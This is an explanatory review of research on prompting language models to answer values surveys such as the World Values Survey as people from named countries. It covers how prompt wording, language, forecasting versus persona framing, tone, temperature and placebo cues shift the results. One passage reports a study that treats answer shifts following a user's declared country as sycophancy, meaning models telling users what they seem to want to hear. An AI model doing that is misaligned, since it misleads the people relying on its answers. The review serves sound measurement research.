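# How prompt wording, answer format and option order change the results of national persona prompting

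## How do researchers make a model answer as a person from a given country?

In national persona prompting, researchers instruct a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer survey questions as a person from a named country. For example, they might ask the model the same question once as a person from Japan and once as a person from Egypt, then compare its answers with those that people in each country gave to human interviewers. They do this partly to study bias, because a model trained mostly on English text may express the values of a few rich countries whatever country the prompt names. Political scientists, sociologists and economists also use models to simulate survey respondents. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice as increasingly common.

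A country persona prompt instructs a model to play a person from a given country. A forecasting prompt instructs it to predict how a person from that country would answer, without playing that person. The baseline answer is the model's reply when the prompt names neither a country nor a persona. The country difference is the gap between a model's answers under two country personas, with everything else equal. To claim that a model can tell Japanese from Egyptian values, researchers need a country difference that does not come from how the question is asked.

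### The surveys

Researchers mostly take their questions from surveys designed for people, such as the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. Its interviewers put a standardised questionnaire to representative national samples in repeated waves, covering topics such as religion, family, work, politics and tolerance. The seventh wave ended in 2022, and the eighth began in January 2024. A typical item asks how important religion is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). This is a closed question, meaning that the respondent chooses from fixed options or a numbered scale.

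The European Values Study, a sister organisation of the World Values Survey, asks many of the same questions in Europe. Under the *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (European Values Study, 2023), the two organisations aim to run joint surveys there with a shared core questionnaire. Researchers call the merged data from both the Integrated Values Surveys. For 2005 to 2022, the data include 393,536 responses from 112 countries and territories.

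The Values Survey Module comes from the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared IBM employees in many countries and argued that national cultures differ along a few dimensions, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. The current questionnaire has 24 questions about values and habits, each with a five-point scale, and yields scores on six dimensions. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* page restricts its use to comparisons between matched samples, meaning groups of respondents who resemble each other in everything but culture. It rules out use with single individuals and in studies of one country. Two country personas given to the same model are very closely matched, since only the country's name differs. However, the module's owners did not intend it for comparing a single persona with a table of published scores.

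*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions for testing models. Of these, 2,203 come from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 353 from the World Values Survey. One Pew item presents the statement "On the whole, men make better business executives than women do" and offers four degrees of agreement plus "Don't know".

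### One prompt, taken apart

Researchers first have to turn a survey question into a prompt. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) includes a complete example, which has five parts.

| Part | Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "I know you are an AI without personal preferences or experiences", and a request not to repeat it | To head off the stock disclaimer |
| Persona line | "Reply from the perspective of an American person." | To set the country |
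| Question | "How important is moderation: having few desires?" | The survey item itself |
| Scale | Five labelled steps, from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance") | To turn an opinion into a number |
| Answer instruction | "my answer is X", where X is a number on the scale, with no explanation | To make the reply easy for a program to read |

Only the persona line changes from country to country. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn added the opening sentence and the answer instruction after preliminary tests, because the models often gave replies that were hard to read as a number.

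The prompt also words the question differently from the original survey. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), the item on moderation is one of four under the words "In your private life, how important is each of the following to you". The prompt drops both "in your private life" and "to you". A human respondent also sees the other three items (time for fun, doing a service to a friend, thrift) on the same page and can weigh moderation against them, whereas Bulté and Rigouts Terryn put each question in a separate conversation. Such changes are hard to avoid, but they mean that the model and the human answer slightly different questions even before researchers study the effect of wording.

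### From reply to number

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn ran every reply through a program that recorded a number if it was the only one in the text and lay on the scale, so "my answer is 3" was recorded as 3. They coded the rest by hand. They converted numbers written as words to digits, replaced ranges such as "between 5 and 7" with their midpoints, and treated refusals and irrelevant answers as missing data. The valid reply rate, which is the share of replies not coded as missing, was 93.5% across all their models and prompts.

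Researchers learn little from a single reply, because most models can give different replies to the same prompt. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every word or number that could come next, and the program draws one at random using these probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts the draw by making each probability p proportional to p^(1/T). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are unchanged. Near 0, the program almost always picks the most likely option, and above 1, unlikely options become more likely.

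Raising the temperature can move a model's average answer towards the middle of the scale, even when the prompt and model stay the same. Suppose a model answering on a three-point scale gives option 1 a probability of 60%, option 2 30% and option 3 10%. At temperature 0 it always answers 1. At temperature 1 its average answer over many draws is 1.5. At temperature 2 the probabilities become roughly 47%, 33% and 19%, and the average rises to 1.72. Abels and colleagues describe this shift as a defect of raising the temperature to make simulated respondents more varied.

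Bulté and Rigouts Terryn ran each prompt twelve times, twice at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. Half the runs also included the system prompt "you are a helpful assistant", a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. On average, 87% of the replies to a prompt matched the most common reply, ranging from 76% for Llama 3.1 to 94% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The next step is to combine answers into a country profile. Moderation feeds into Hofstede's indulgence dimension, for which Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, set out the weights. With each item standing for the average answer in a country, the score is

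indulgence = 35 × (item 12 − item 11) + 40 × (item 17 − item 16) + a constant

where item 12 is moderation, item 11 is time for fun, item 16 is being a happy person and item 17 is how often others prevent one from doing what one wants. The constant behind the published human scores is not public. If the American persona's average on moderation goes from 3 to 4, the indulgence score rises by 35 points, and the published country scores mostly lie between 0 and 100. A small change in the answer to one question can thus move a country a long way.

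Bulté and Rigouts Terryn rescaled World Values Survey answers to run from 0 to 1, so that a 7 on a ten-point scale becomes 0.67, and treated the list of rescaled averages as the country's profile. For each question, they checked whether the model's high-scoring personas belonged to countries where people also score high. For each country, they checked whether the persona's pattern of answers across all questions resembled that of its people. The second check is easier to pass because human profiles in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States correlate strongly with one another. A model that gave Dutch answers under every persona would still look well matched to Germans and Americans.

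Some researchers use the model's probabilities for the answer options instead of its written reply. Durmus and colleagues compared these probabilities with the share of people in each country who chose each option. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. To bring in the country, they used a forecasting prompt, which asked how someone from that country would respond.

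This way of scoring shows when a country prompt shifts a model's answers too far, which averages can hide. When asked about sex between unmarried adults, the 2023 model they tested gave "Morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% at baseline and 73.9% with Russia in the prompt. Among actual Russians, the figure was about 31%. The prompt moved the answer in the right direction but went far past the Russian figure, so it underrepresented Russians who think otherwise.

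### The cultural map

Much of this research reports its results as positions on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, a chart that places countries on two axes computed from ten survey questions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed it from World Values Survey data. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and tracks the role of religious doctrine in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains this second axis as how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin.

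The ten questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, goals for the country and the qualities children should learn. Researchers reduce the ten answers to two coordinates using principal component analysis, which finds two weighted sums of the answers that together capture as much as possible of the differences between respondents. A country's position is the average of its respondents' coordinates.

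A model's answers go through the same arithmetic. The researcher expresses each answer relative to the human average and spread, applies the weights that came from the human data, and obtains a point on the map. The error is then the straight-line distance d between the model's point and the country's point:

d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

The map is convenient, but its two axes account for only 39% of the variation in the human answers to the ten questions, and quite different sets of answers can land on the same point.

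### The study that spread the method

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) made national persona prompting widely known. The journal PNAS Nexus published the final version in September 2024, and other researchers have since reused the paper's persona line. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of attitudes to mental health, quotes it with China as the country. The 2023 paper's results are now dated because they concern five OpenAI models released between 2020 and May 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

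Tao and colleagues put the ten map questions to each model in English. For the baseline, they told the model only that it was "an average human being", which is also a kind of persona, but one without a country. The country version for Thailand read "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand", followed by a note that the model was responding to a survey question. They tested 107 countries and territories at temperature 0. Instead of repeating runs, they used ten wordings of the description, replacing "average human being" with terms such as "typical person", "individual" and "world citizen", and averaged the ten resulting positions. GPT-3 got only one wording because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could test the others.

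Without a country persona, all five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's distance was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. Adding a country persona to the prompt reduced the average error for every model.

| Model | Mean distance, baseline | Mean distance, country persona prompt | Countries that came closer |
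|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The last two columns measure different things. GPT-3 improved for four in five countries, but its average error barely changed. GPT-4o improved for fewer countries, but its average improvement was three times as large. In one of its best cases, Jordan, the error fell from 4.10 to 0.36. GPT-4o's average error of 1.57 is still large, about the distance between its baseline position and Uruguay.

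With GPT-4o, naming the country in the prompt increased the error for Finland from 0.20 to 2.43, for Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48, and for Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. The baseline answers were already close to the Finnish position, so a persona prompt that had no effect would have kept the error small. Instead, adding Finland to the prompt moved the answers by at least 2.2 units (the difference between the two distances), and in a wrong direction. Tao and colleagues conclude that for some European countries near its default position, the model reflects local values poorly when the prompt names the country. Alternatively, the persona line may change the answers regardless of what the model has learned about Finns. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

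In one study, researchers averaged results over ten prompt wordings. They saw no systematic pattern in the wordings' influence, but wrote that this averaging was not a comprehensive test of prompt wording, and that both the language and the phrasing of the prompts might affect the results. The ten wordings differed only in a noun and an adjective, while the questions, scales and answer instructions stayed the same.

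The problem persists in newer models. Abels and colleagues tested models from the GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families, among others. When prompted to answer as a "typical human", Gemma 4 gave answers that placed it in the Catholic European zone of the cultural map. Under country persona prompts, its answers still fell short of the target countries' positions. The researchers also simulated 2,000 respondents for each prompt, and many landed on exactly the same point, while human respondents from one country were spread widely across the map.

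### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and validity is whether a measurement captures what researchers say it captures. A model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time, so it is highly reliable in the narrowest sense. But the reply may still change when someone rewords the question or reverses the scale without changing the meaning. Such a change is a format effect, and this report treats it as a sign of low reliability.

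The human instruments have troubles of their own. Gerlach and Eriksson gave three of the six scales in the Values Survey Module to 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students. To test reliability they used Cronbach's alpha, which rises when the items of a scale vary together from country to country. For k items with an average correlation r between them,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

and researchers usually want a value above 0.70. The four individualism items reached 0.04, the indulgence items 0.31 and the power distance items −0.71, which implies an average correlation of about −0.12. The items of that last scale tended, if anything, to pull against each other. As a test of validity Gerlach and Eriksson compared their country scores with the published ones and found correlations of 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence, where 0.60 would have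 been adequate. A more uniform subsample of young female students gave alphas that were no better than 0.37. When a persona's score on one of these dimensions disagrees with the published score for its country, then, the model is not the only suspect.

Validity is even harder to establish for a model. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that these surveys were not designed for language models and have limited validity when used on them. Tao and colleagues added that people's answers to such surveys correlate with their real-world behaviour, but that researchers cannot assume the same of a model's answers.

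### Choices that are easy to miss

Much of what could move the answers gets settled while a researcher is merely trying to make the prompt work:

- The persona can have a nationality ("an American person") or a place of birth and residence, and it may or may not be "average".
- Tao and colleagues put the persona line in the system prompt. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn put it in the same message as the question.
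- Scales have a direction. In Tao and colleagues' prompts the question on homosexuality introduces 1, "never justifiable", before 10, and the otherwise similar question on abortion introduces 10 first.
- The sample questions in GlobalOpinionQA offer "Don't know"; the ten prompts for the cultural map do not.
- Tao and colleagues refined the answer instructions question by question until the models complied, which selects for wordings that produce a number.
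- Temperature and the number of runs decide whether the result is the model's likeliest answer or an average over several.
- Someone has to decide what to do with "between 5 and 7", and with a refusal.

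## Does it matter how the country is brought into the prompt?

The way a prompt brings in the country affects how closely the same model's answers match those of that country's people, and can even change how models rank. Tao and colleagues used a country persona prompt and Durmus and colleagues used a forecasting prompt, so neither team could compare the two.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put four kinds side by side.

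| Way of bringing in the country | English wording, with Egypt as the example | What the model has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | None; the question simply appears in Arabic | Whether the language implies anything about the answer |
| User's country | "I am from Egypt." | Whether to adapt to the person asking |
| Country persona prompt | "Answer as if you are from Egypt." | What to say as an Egyptian |
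| Forecasting prompt | "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" | What Egyptians tend to say |

On a factual question, the wording should make no difference. Whether a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive has one answer, no matter who asks or who replies. Questions of value are less clear, because a user who writes "I am from Egypt" and then asks whether divorce can be justified may want the view common in Egypt, the model's usual answer, or a mix of both. Wedgwood and colleagues take no side on what a model should do in this case. But *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Venkata, 2026) treats some of these shifts as sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The study adds sentences such as "I am from India" to prompts in English and in local languages, and counts a shift as sycophantic if it follows the declared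 country whatever the language.

### Measuring whether an answer moved the right way

Wedgwood and colleagues asked 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 pairings of language and country. The languages were Arabic (Egypt, Jordan, Morocco), English (Great Britain, Kenya, the United States), Spanish (Argentina, Colombia, Mexico), French (Canada), Hindi (India), Russian (Russia) and Chinese (China). The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model. The 21,008 replies work out to one for each combination of model, question, wording and pairing. A single reply is weak evidence, but each average over all the pairings rests on up to 1,313 replies.

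For every reply they computed

directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where B is the model's baseline answer to the English question, R is its answer under the prompt being tested, and H is the spread of answers that people in the country gave. The distance d runs from 0 to 1. If the options have no natural order, d is the share of people who chose something other than the model's answer. If they lie on a scale, d is the average distance along the scale between people's answers and the model's. A positive result means that the prompt brought the model closer to the country's people, and a negative one that it pushed the model away.

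If 62% of a country's people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, a model whose baseline answer is no starts at a distance of 0.62. If a persona prompt changes the answer to yes, the distance falls to 0.38 and the directional alignment is 0.24. If the baseline answer had been yes, the prompt could not have reduced the distance, and a switch to no would have increased it by 0.24.

Across all questions and countries, GPT-5.4's baseline answers were an average distance of 0.343 from the human answers. The forecasting prompt reduced this distance by about a fifth, to 0.270. The persona prompt reduced it by about an eleventh, from 0.344 to 0.313. (The starting points differ slightly because each average includes only the questions that the model answered.) Telling the model where the user came from reduced the distance by 0.007, and translating the question without naming a country increased it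 by 0.005.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Country persona prompt | Forecasting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting beat the persona prompt in all 13 pairings for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 for Qwen. Gemini's narrow lead over GPT-5.4 deserves some caution because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

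Every prompt, including the forecasting one, ended by telling the model, if unsure, to choose the option "that best matches your view". A model asked how an Egyptian would answer was therefore also asked for its own opinion, which may have weakened the forecasts. Forecasting still came out ahead for three models, and a clearer instruction might have widened the lead.

### Why the distance can seldom reach zero

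Part of the remaining gap of 0.270 would be there whatever GPT-5.4 answered, because the model gives one answer for a country whose people disagree. The distance could be zero only if everyone in the country gave the same answer. In the yes-or-no example, 38% of the people said no, so even the best possible reply leaves a distance of 0.38.

The same holds on longer scales. Suppose people split 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% over four ordered options. A model that picks either middle option is 0.30 away from that split, and no single answer does better. A model that perfectly imitated a different citizen each time, in the right proportions, would do worse, averaging 0.38, because it would sometimes pick an end of the scale, which is 0.50 away. A model therefore scores better on this measure by giving a middle answer than by imitating individuals faithfully.

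This could favour forecasting a little, because "how would someone from Egypt answer?" calls for the most likely answer, while "answer as if you are from Egypt" also allows an answer that few Egyptians would give. I doubt this explains much of the difference, though, because models rarely give such answers.

### Claude's exception, and the countries and topics that improve

Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved closer to the human answers by almost the same amount whether the user named their country, the prompt assigned a persona, or the prompt asked for a forecast of a person's answers. Forecasting beat the persona prompt in 7 of Claude's 13 pairings, about what chance would give. Claude's answers moved further from the baseline under the persona prompt (0.192) and the forecasting prompt (0.209) than when the user named a country (0.150), but the extra movement brought them no closer to the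 human answers. Claude's baseline gap of about 0.31 was smaller than GPT-5.4's, but that explains only part of why the wording made so little difference, because Qwen started with nearly the same gap and still gained more from forecasting.

The gains from forecasting also varied by country. Jordan had the largest gain for every model except Claude, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. Great Britain, Canada and the United States gained least. With the forecasting prompt, GPT-5.4 improved by 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, while Qwen's answers moved further from the human ones in all three countries. In these countries, answers improved on about a quarter of the questions and got worse on about 40%. This can happen when the baseline answer is already the best one available, as in the yes-or-no example, because any change then makes the result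 worse.

Forecasting helped most on questions about religion and science, where GPT-5.4 and Qwen each gained 0.187 and Gemini gained 0.175. This was also Claude's clearest success. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also gained more than 0.1 on questions about work and the economy. Questions about trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption were much harder, and Qwen's forecasts on trust and on democracy were slightly worse than its baseline answers. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust reported in China. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models reproduce broad, well-known contrasts between countries more easily than differences that require detailed knowledge of a country's institutions.

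The wording can change which model looks better. On the Russian questions, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, a small Russian model, gained 0.020 from the persona prompt, and GPT-5.4 gained 0.012. With the forecasting prompt, YandexGPT gained 0.010 and GPT-5.4 gained 0.081. YandexGPT's lead of 0.008 with the persona prompt is tiny and rests on one country, so a test using only personas would be weak evidence that a local model knows its country best. GPT-5.4's lead with the forecasting prompt is much larger. The Arabic model Jais-2-8B did worse than all four larger models on Arabic forecasts, with an average loss of 0.022.

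### Language against nationality

All the country prompts in this comparison were in the local language, so it cannot show whether English prompts would have worked better. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested that in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. They put 63 survey items to ten models for 11 countries, each with a different language, using four prompt variants and running each combination 12 times, for a total of 332,640 replies. The study appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are out of date.

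The study used four prompt variants. The first asked in the local language for the perspective of "a human", without naming a country. The second, also in the local language, asked for the perspective of a person of a specific nationality, such as a Turkish person. The third asked for that national perspective in English. The fourth requested no perspective, and the researchers dropped it from the main analysis because models sometimes answered as a human and sometimes as an AI.

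| Prompt | Country differences, Hofstede dimensions | Country differences, World Values Survey | Match with the country's overall profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Local language, nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English, nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The numbers are average correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The middle two columns compare countries on each dimension or question, and the last compares answers across 23 World Values Survey questions within each country. Naming the nationality helped on every measure. Also using the local language made the country differences less accurate and barely changed the match with each country's overall profile.

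On the World Values Survey questions, switching the language made answers vary between countries almost as much as naming a nationality in English did, and on the Hofstede questions it made them vary more. The result for language was still weak because this variation had little to do with how people in those countries differ.

Translation explains some of the change in results. The English survey asks about "having casual sex". The official German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage. People in each country answered the translated question, so a prompt in the local language matches the survey they took more closely than an English prompt does. Even so, local-language prompts reproduced the differences between countries less well than English prompts did.

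*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, by Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), is more favourable to language, reporting that changing the prompt's language can significantly improve the match with opinion in the corresponding country. The two findings are partly compatible, because Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also found positive correlations using language alone. Among the newer models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested, however, only Gemini came closer to the human answers through language alone, and only by 0.012.

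### The pull toward a few countries

Naming a nationality improved the match with people from that country, but the persona's answers were often closer to those of people from another country. In the English prompts, the Indian persona's answers correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians, 0.67 with those of Germans and 0.72 with those of Americans. For the Brazilian persona, the correlation was 0.40 with Brazilians and 0.76 with Germans. Across all prompts and models, answers best matched those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. The Chinese and European models showed the same tendency as the American ones.

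Egypt was the main exception. When asked in English for an Arab perspective, the models gave answers far from their usual profile, and their match with Dutch respondents fell to 0.17. But they matched Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) better than Egyptians (0.48). The models seem to have portrayed a religious, conservative society in general more than Egypt in particular.

Naming the country sometimes made answers less accurate. Only 25% of Japanese respondents put hard work among the five most important qualities for children to learn, the lowest share of the 11 countries. The models chose it in 51% of replies to prompts in Japanese, in 72% when those prompts also asked for a Japanese perspective, and in 73% when prompts in English asked for that perspective. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn suspect that a stereotype is the cause. They also saw Llama begin several answers with "Comrade" when it was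 answering as a Russian.

### Would an irrelevant detail have done the same?

Adding an irrelevant detail to a prompt can change a model's answer, so a different answer after naming a country does not prove that the model used any knowledge of that country. Drug trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo and comparing them with patients who receive the drug.

Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, applied this idea to prompts. Some of their cues were linked to culture, such as a country or a typical food, and others were not, such as a house number or a programming language. They combined both kinds with questions on which culture should matter, such as those about etiquette, and questions on which it should not, such as school and university exam questions. A model that responded only to culture would give the same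 answers whatever the house number, and its exam answers would not change with the country either.

Llama 3, Mistral v0.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed this test. Their answers varied significantly under both kinds of cue and on both kinds of question, while GPT-4's did not. These are old models, so the result doesn't show how current ones behave. Mukherjee and colleagues also note that a fair number of the supposedly neutral questions turned out to be culturally sensitive, so some of the variation on them may have been legitimate, but this does not justify answers that change with the house number.

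*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports a second placebo test, in which GPT-4o and a Claude model did rating tasks. Irrelevant details again changed the ratings substantially, in some cases more than demographic details did. But the changes were similar whichever irrelevant detail was used, whereas particular demographic attributes shifted the ratings more systematically. An irrelevant detail can therefore change the answers as much as a demographic one without shifting them in the same direction.

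This is a reason to look at directional alignment before the size of a shift. In the 2026 comparison, translating the question moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137 on average but brought them no closer to the human answers. Random disturbance could produce that result, but it could hardly explain why three models all came much closer to the human answers on religion when given a forecasting prompt. It might explain gains as small as the 0.007 that GPT-5.4 made when the prompt gave the user's country, so a placebo prompt would be a useful check there.

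### One persona, several cues

Researchers can describe the same person in many ways, even within a single approach. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, by Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), sorts the common descriptions into nine types. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are a..."), ask it to think of someone, or stage an interview. Each of these formats can state the person's group in ordinary words, list it as an attribute, or hint at it through a name such as "Ms. Garcia".

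In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of cueing a persona in seven models on four writing and advice tasks. The responses correlated highly across cues, yet varied enough to change conclusions about how models treat different groups. Weeber and colleagues advise against drawing such conclusions from a single cue, especially a very explicit one that real users would seldom write. Their personas described social groups within the user population and the tasks were not surveys, so the size of the effect may differ for national values.

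*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that responses were more alike when different groups were introduced by the same cue than when the same group was introduced by different cues. If this held for countries, an Egyptian and a Japanese persona described in the same way would give more similar answers than two Egyptian personas described differently. The paper attributes the result to differences in how strongly cues suggest a group and in what else they suggest. A name, for instance, may also suggest a class or a generation.

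Some wordings change the question itself. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) asks models to answer from the perspective of values and norms "widely shared" in a culture, while avoiding stereotypes. This asks for a society's norms, which a person can know without agreeing with them. A separate prompt in the same study asks the model to simulate one respondent with a given demographic profile. That is closer to the World Values Survey, which records what individuals say about themselves.

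The type of cue can also change which countries appear unfamiliar to a model. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) took a neutral conversation, added either "I am from ..." or details typical of a country without naming it, and counted how often the model's answer to a subjective question changed. Few changes may mean that a country is close to the model's default, or that the model failed to use the cue. The United States caused the most changes in Qwen-32B and Gemma-31B when the user named the country, which is surprising because surveys often place models near American values. In one model, Brazil caused the fewest changes when the user named it and the most when the conversation only hinted at it, possibly because the hints fitted other Latin American countries equally well. The estimates for single countries are uncertain, and the researchers treat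 them as trends, not as a ranking.

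## How far do paraphrase and tone move the answers?

Two researchers can use the same kind of cue for the same country and still write different prompts, because one writes warmly and the other curtly, or because one writes "person" and the other "individual". Any resulting change in the answers is a format effect. Tao and colleagues tried to allow for this by averaging over ten wordings, all in the same neutral tone. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, reused those wordings, added two more tones and measured how much the answers changed.

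None of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts names a country. Each describes a generic human being, so the results show how precisely researchers can place a model on the cultural map when it is not assigned a nationality. They did not test whether an Egyptian and a Japanese persona would move as far, or would move together.

### Thirty descriptions of a human being

Each of the ten wordings comes in three tones, which look like this for the average human being:

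| Tone | What follows "You are an average human being" |
|---|---|
| Standard | "responding to the following survey question" |
| Friendly | "Please take a moment to share your honest thoughts on the following survey question." |
| Combative | "Answer the following survey question directly and decisively." |

Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve models the ten questions behind the cultural map. They asked in English, once with each of the thirty system prompts, and repeated the first standard prompt ten times for every question to see how much the answers vary by chance. They ran these queries in 2026, but only one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is recent. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the nine small open models (among them Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 and three sizes of Qwen2.5) date from 2024 or earlier, so most of the results describe older models.

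The "combative" prompts are merely blunt. It is also doubtful that all thirty prompts make the same request. A model asked for its "honest thoughts" might give its own default view instead of an average person's, and an instruction to answer "decisively" might push answers towards the ends of the scale. The wording "world citizen" suggests someone with weak national attachments, which could affect answers to the question about national pride. Within the friendly and combative tones, the added sentence also varies between wordings ("We'd love to hear what you think", "Feel free to share your honest perspective"), so it is hard to separate the effect of the tone from that of a particular phrase.

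### Shifts on the cultural map

Mistral-7B had the largest shift, at 2.41 map units. That is about the average distance between GPT-4o's baseline position and a country in the study by Tao and colleagues, although the two maps use slightly different sets of countries.

Mistral-7B's answers moved the most with tone, but this result is uncertain because the model gave a usable answer to only 18 of the 30 prompts on God, and to 18 on abortion. Its average positions in the three tones may therefore come from different sets of wordings. Qwen2.5-3B moved the least, never by more than 0.11 units. Averaged over the models, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed answers towards self-expression and secular-rational values. The combative tone had the largest average effect on the secular axis, at 0.51 units.

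This common direction matters more for survey practice than the largest shift does. Averaging over several wordings reduces effects that point in different directions, but it doesn't reduce an effect of tone that all the wordings share. A researcher who wrote ten blunt prompts would get ten similar positions, all shifted the same way, and could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

A different choice of tone is very unlikely to have reversed the broad finding about Western values. In the standard tone, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map landed in its self-expression half, including the Chinese ones (the other two refused too many questions). The other tones on average push answers further in the same direction. The models' exact coordinates are less reliable. GPT-4o and the Chinese model Yi-6B were 0.52 units apart, about as much as the combative tone added on the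 secular axis, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from which of them lies closer to a given country.

### The noise-to-signal ratio

To judge single answers, Nguyen and Ahmad compute three spreads for each model and question. Each is a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a set of answers from their average. The seed spread comes from the ten repeats of one prompt (a seed is the number that starts the random draw), and the prompt spread comes from the thirty different prompts. The spread between models comes from the average answers of the twelve models. They then calculate

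noise-to-signal ratio = (seed spread + prompt spread) / spread between models

Mistral-7B's ratings of the importance of God from 1 to 10 had a seed spread of 2.26 and a prompt spread of 3.74. The spread between models on that question was 1.90, so the ratio is (2.26 + 3.74) / 1.90 = 3.16.

Nguyen and Ahmad regard an answer as too noisy to tell that model from the others when the ratio exceeds 1. This happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%), where each case is one model on one question. Refusals removed three of the 120 possible cases. The ratio exceeded 2 in 14 cases and reached 5.56 for AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, on abortion.

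Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its ratios well. GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two, although both went through the same procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded it on one, Qwen2.5-3B on none and Yi-6B on nine. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that larger models may hedge or rephrase a number in ways that the study's program records as a different answer, but they have no direct evidence for this.

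The next table sets out some of the cases. Its last column combines the two kinds of noise in another way, explained below.

| Model and question | Seed spread | Prompt spread | Spread between models | Ratio | Ratio with squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, importance of God | 2.26 | 3.74 | 1.90 | 3.16 | 2.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini, signing petitions | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 1.78 | 1.27 |
| Yi-6B, qualities for children | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.69 | 1.27 |
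| GPT-4o-mini, trust in people | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, homosexuality | 0.00 | 1.23 | 2.16 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

### How much the ratio can carry

Nguyen and Ahmad call the spread between models the "cultural signal", but it doesn't compare countries. The ratio shows whether Mistral-7B's answer stands out from Yi-6B's, not whether Egypt's stands out from Japan's. Suppose a model rates the importance of God at 9 as an Egyptian and at 4 as a Japanese person, with a prompt spread of 1 for both. The difference between the countries is clear whatever other models answer. Yet as the other models came closer to giving the same two answers, the spread between models would fall towards zero and the ratio would rise without limit.

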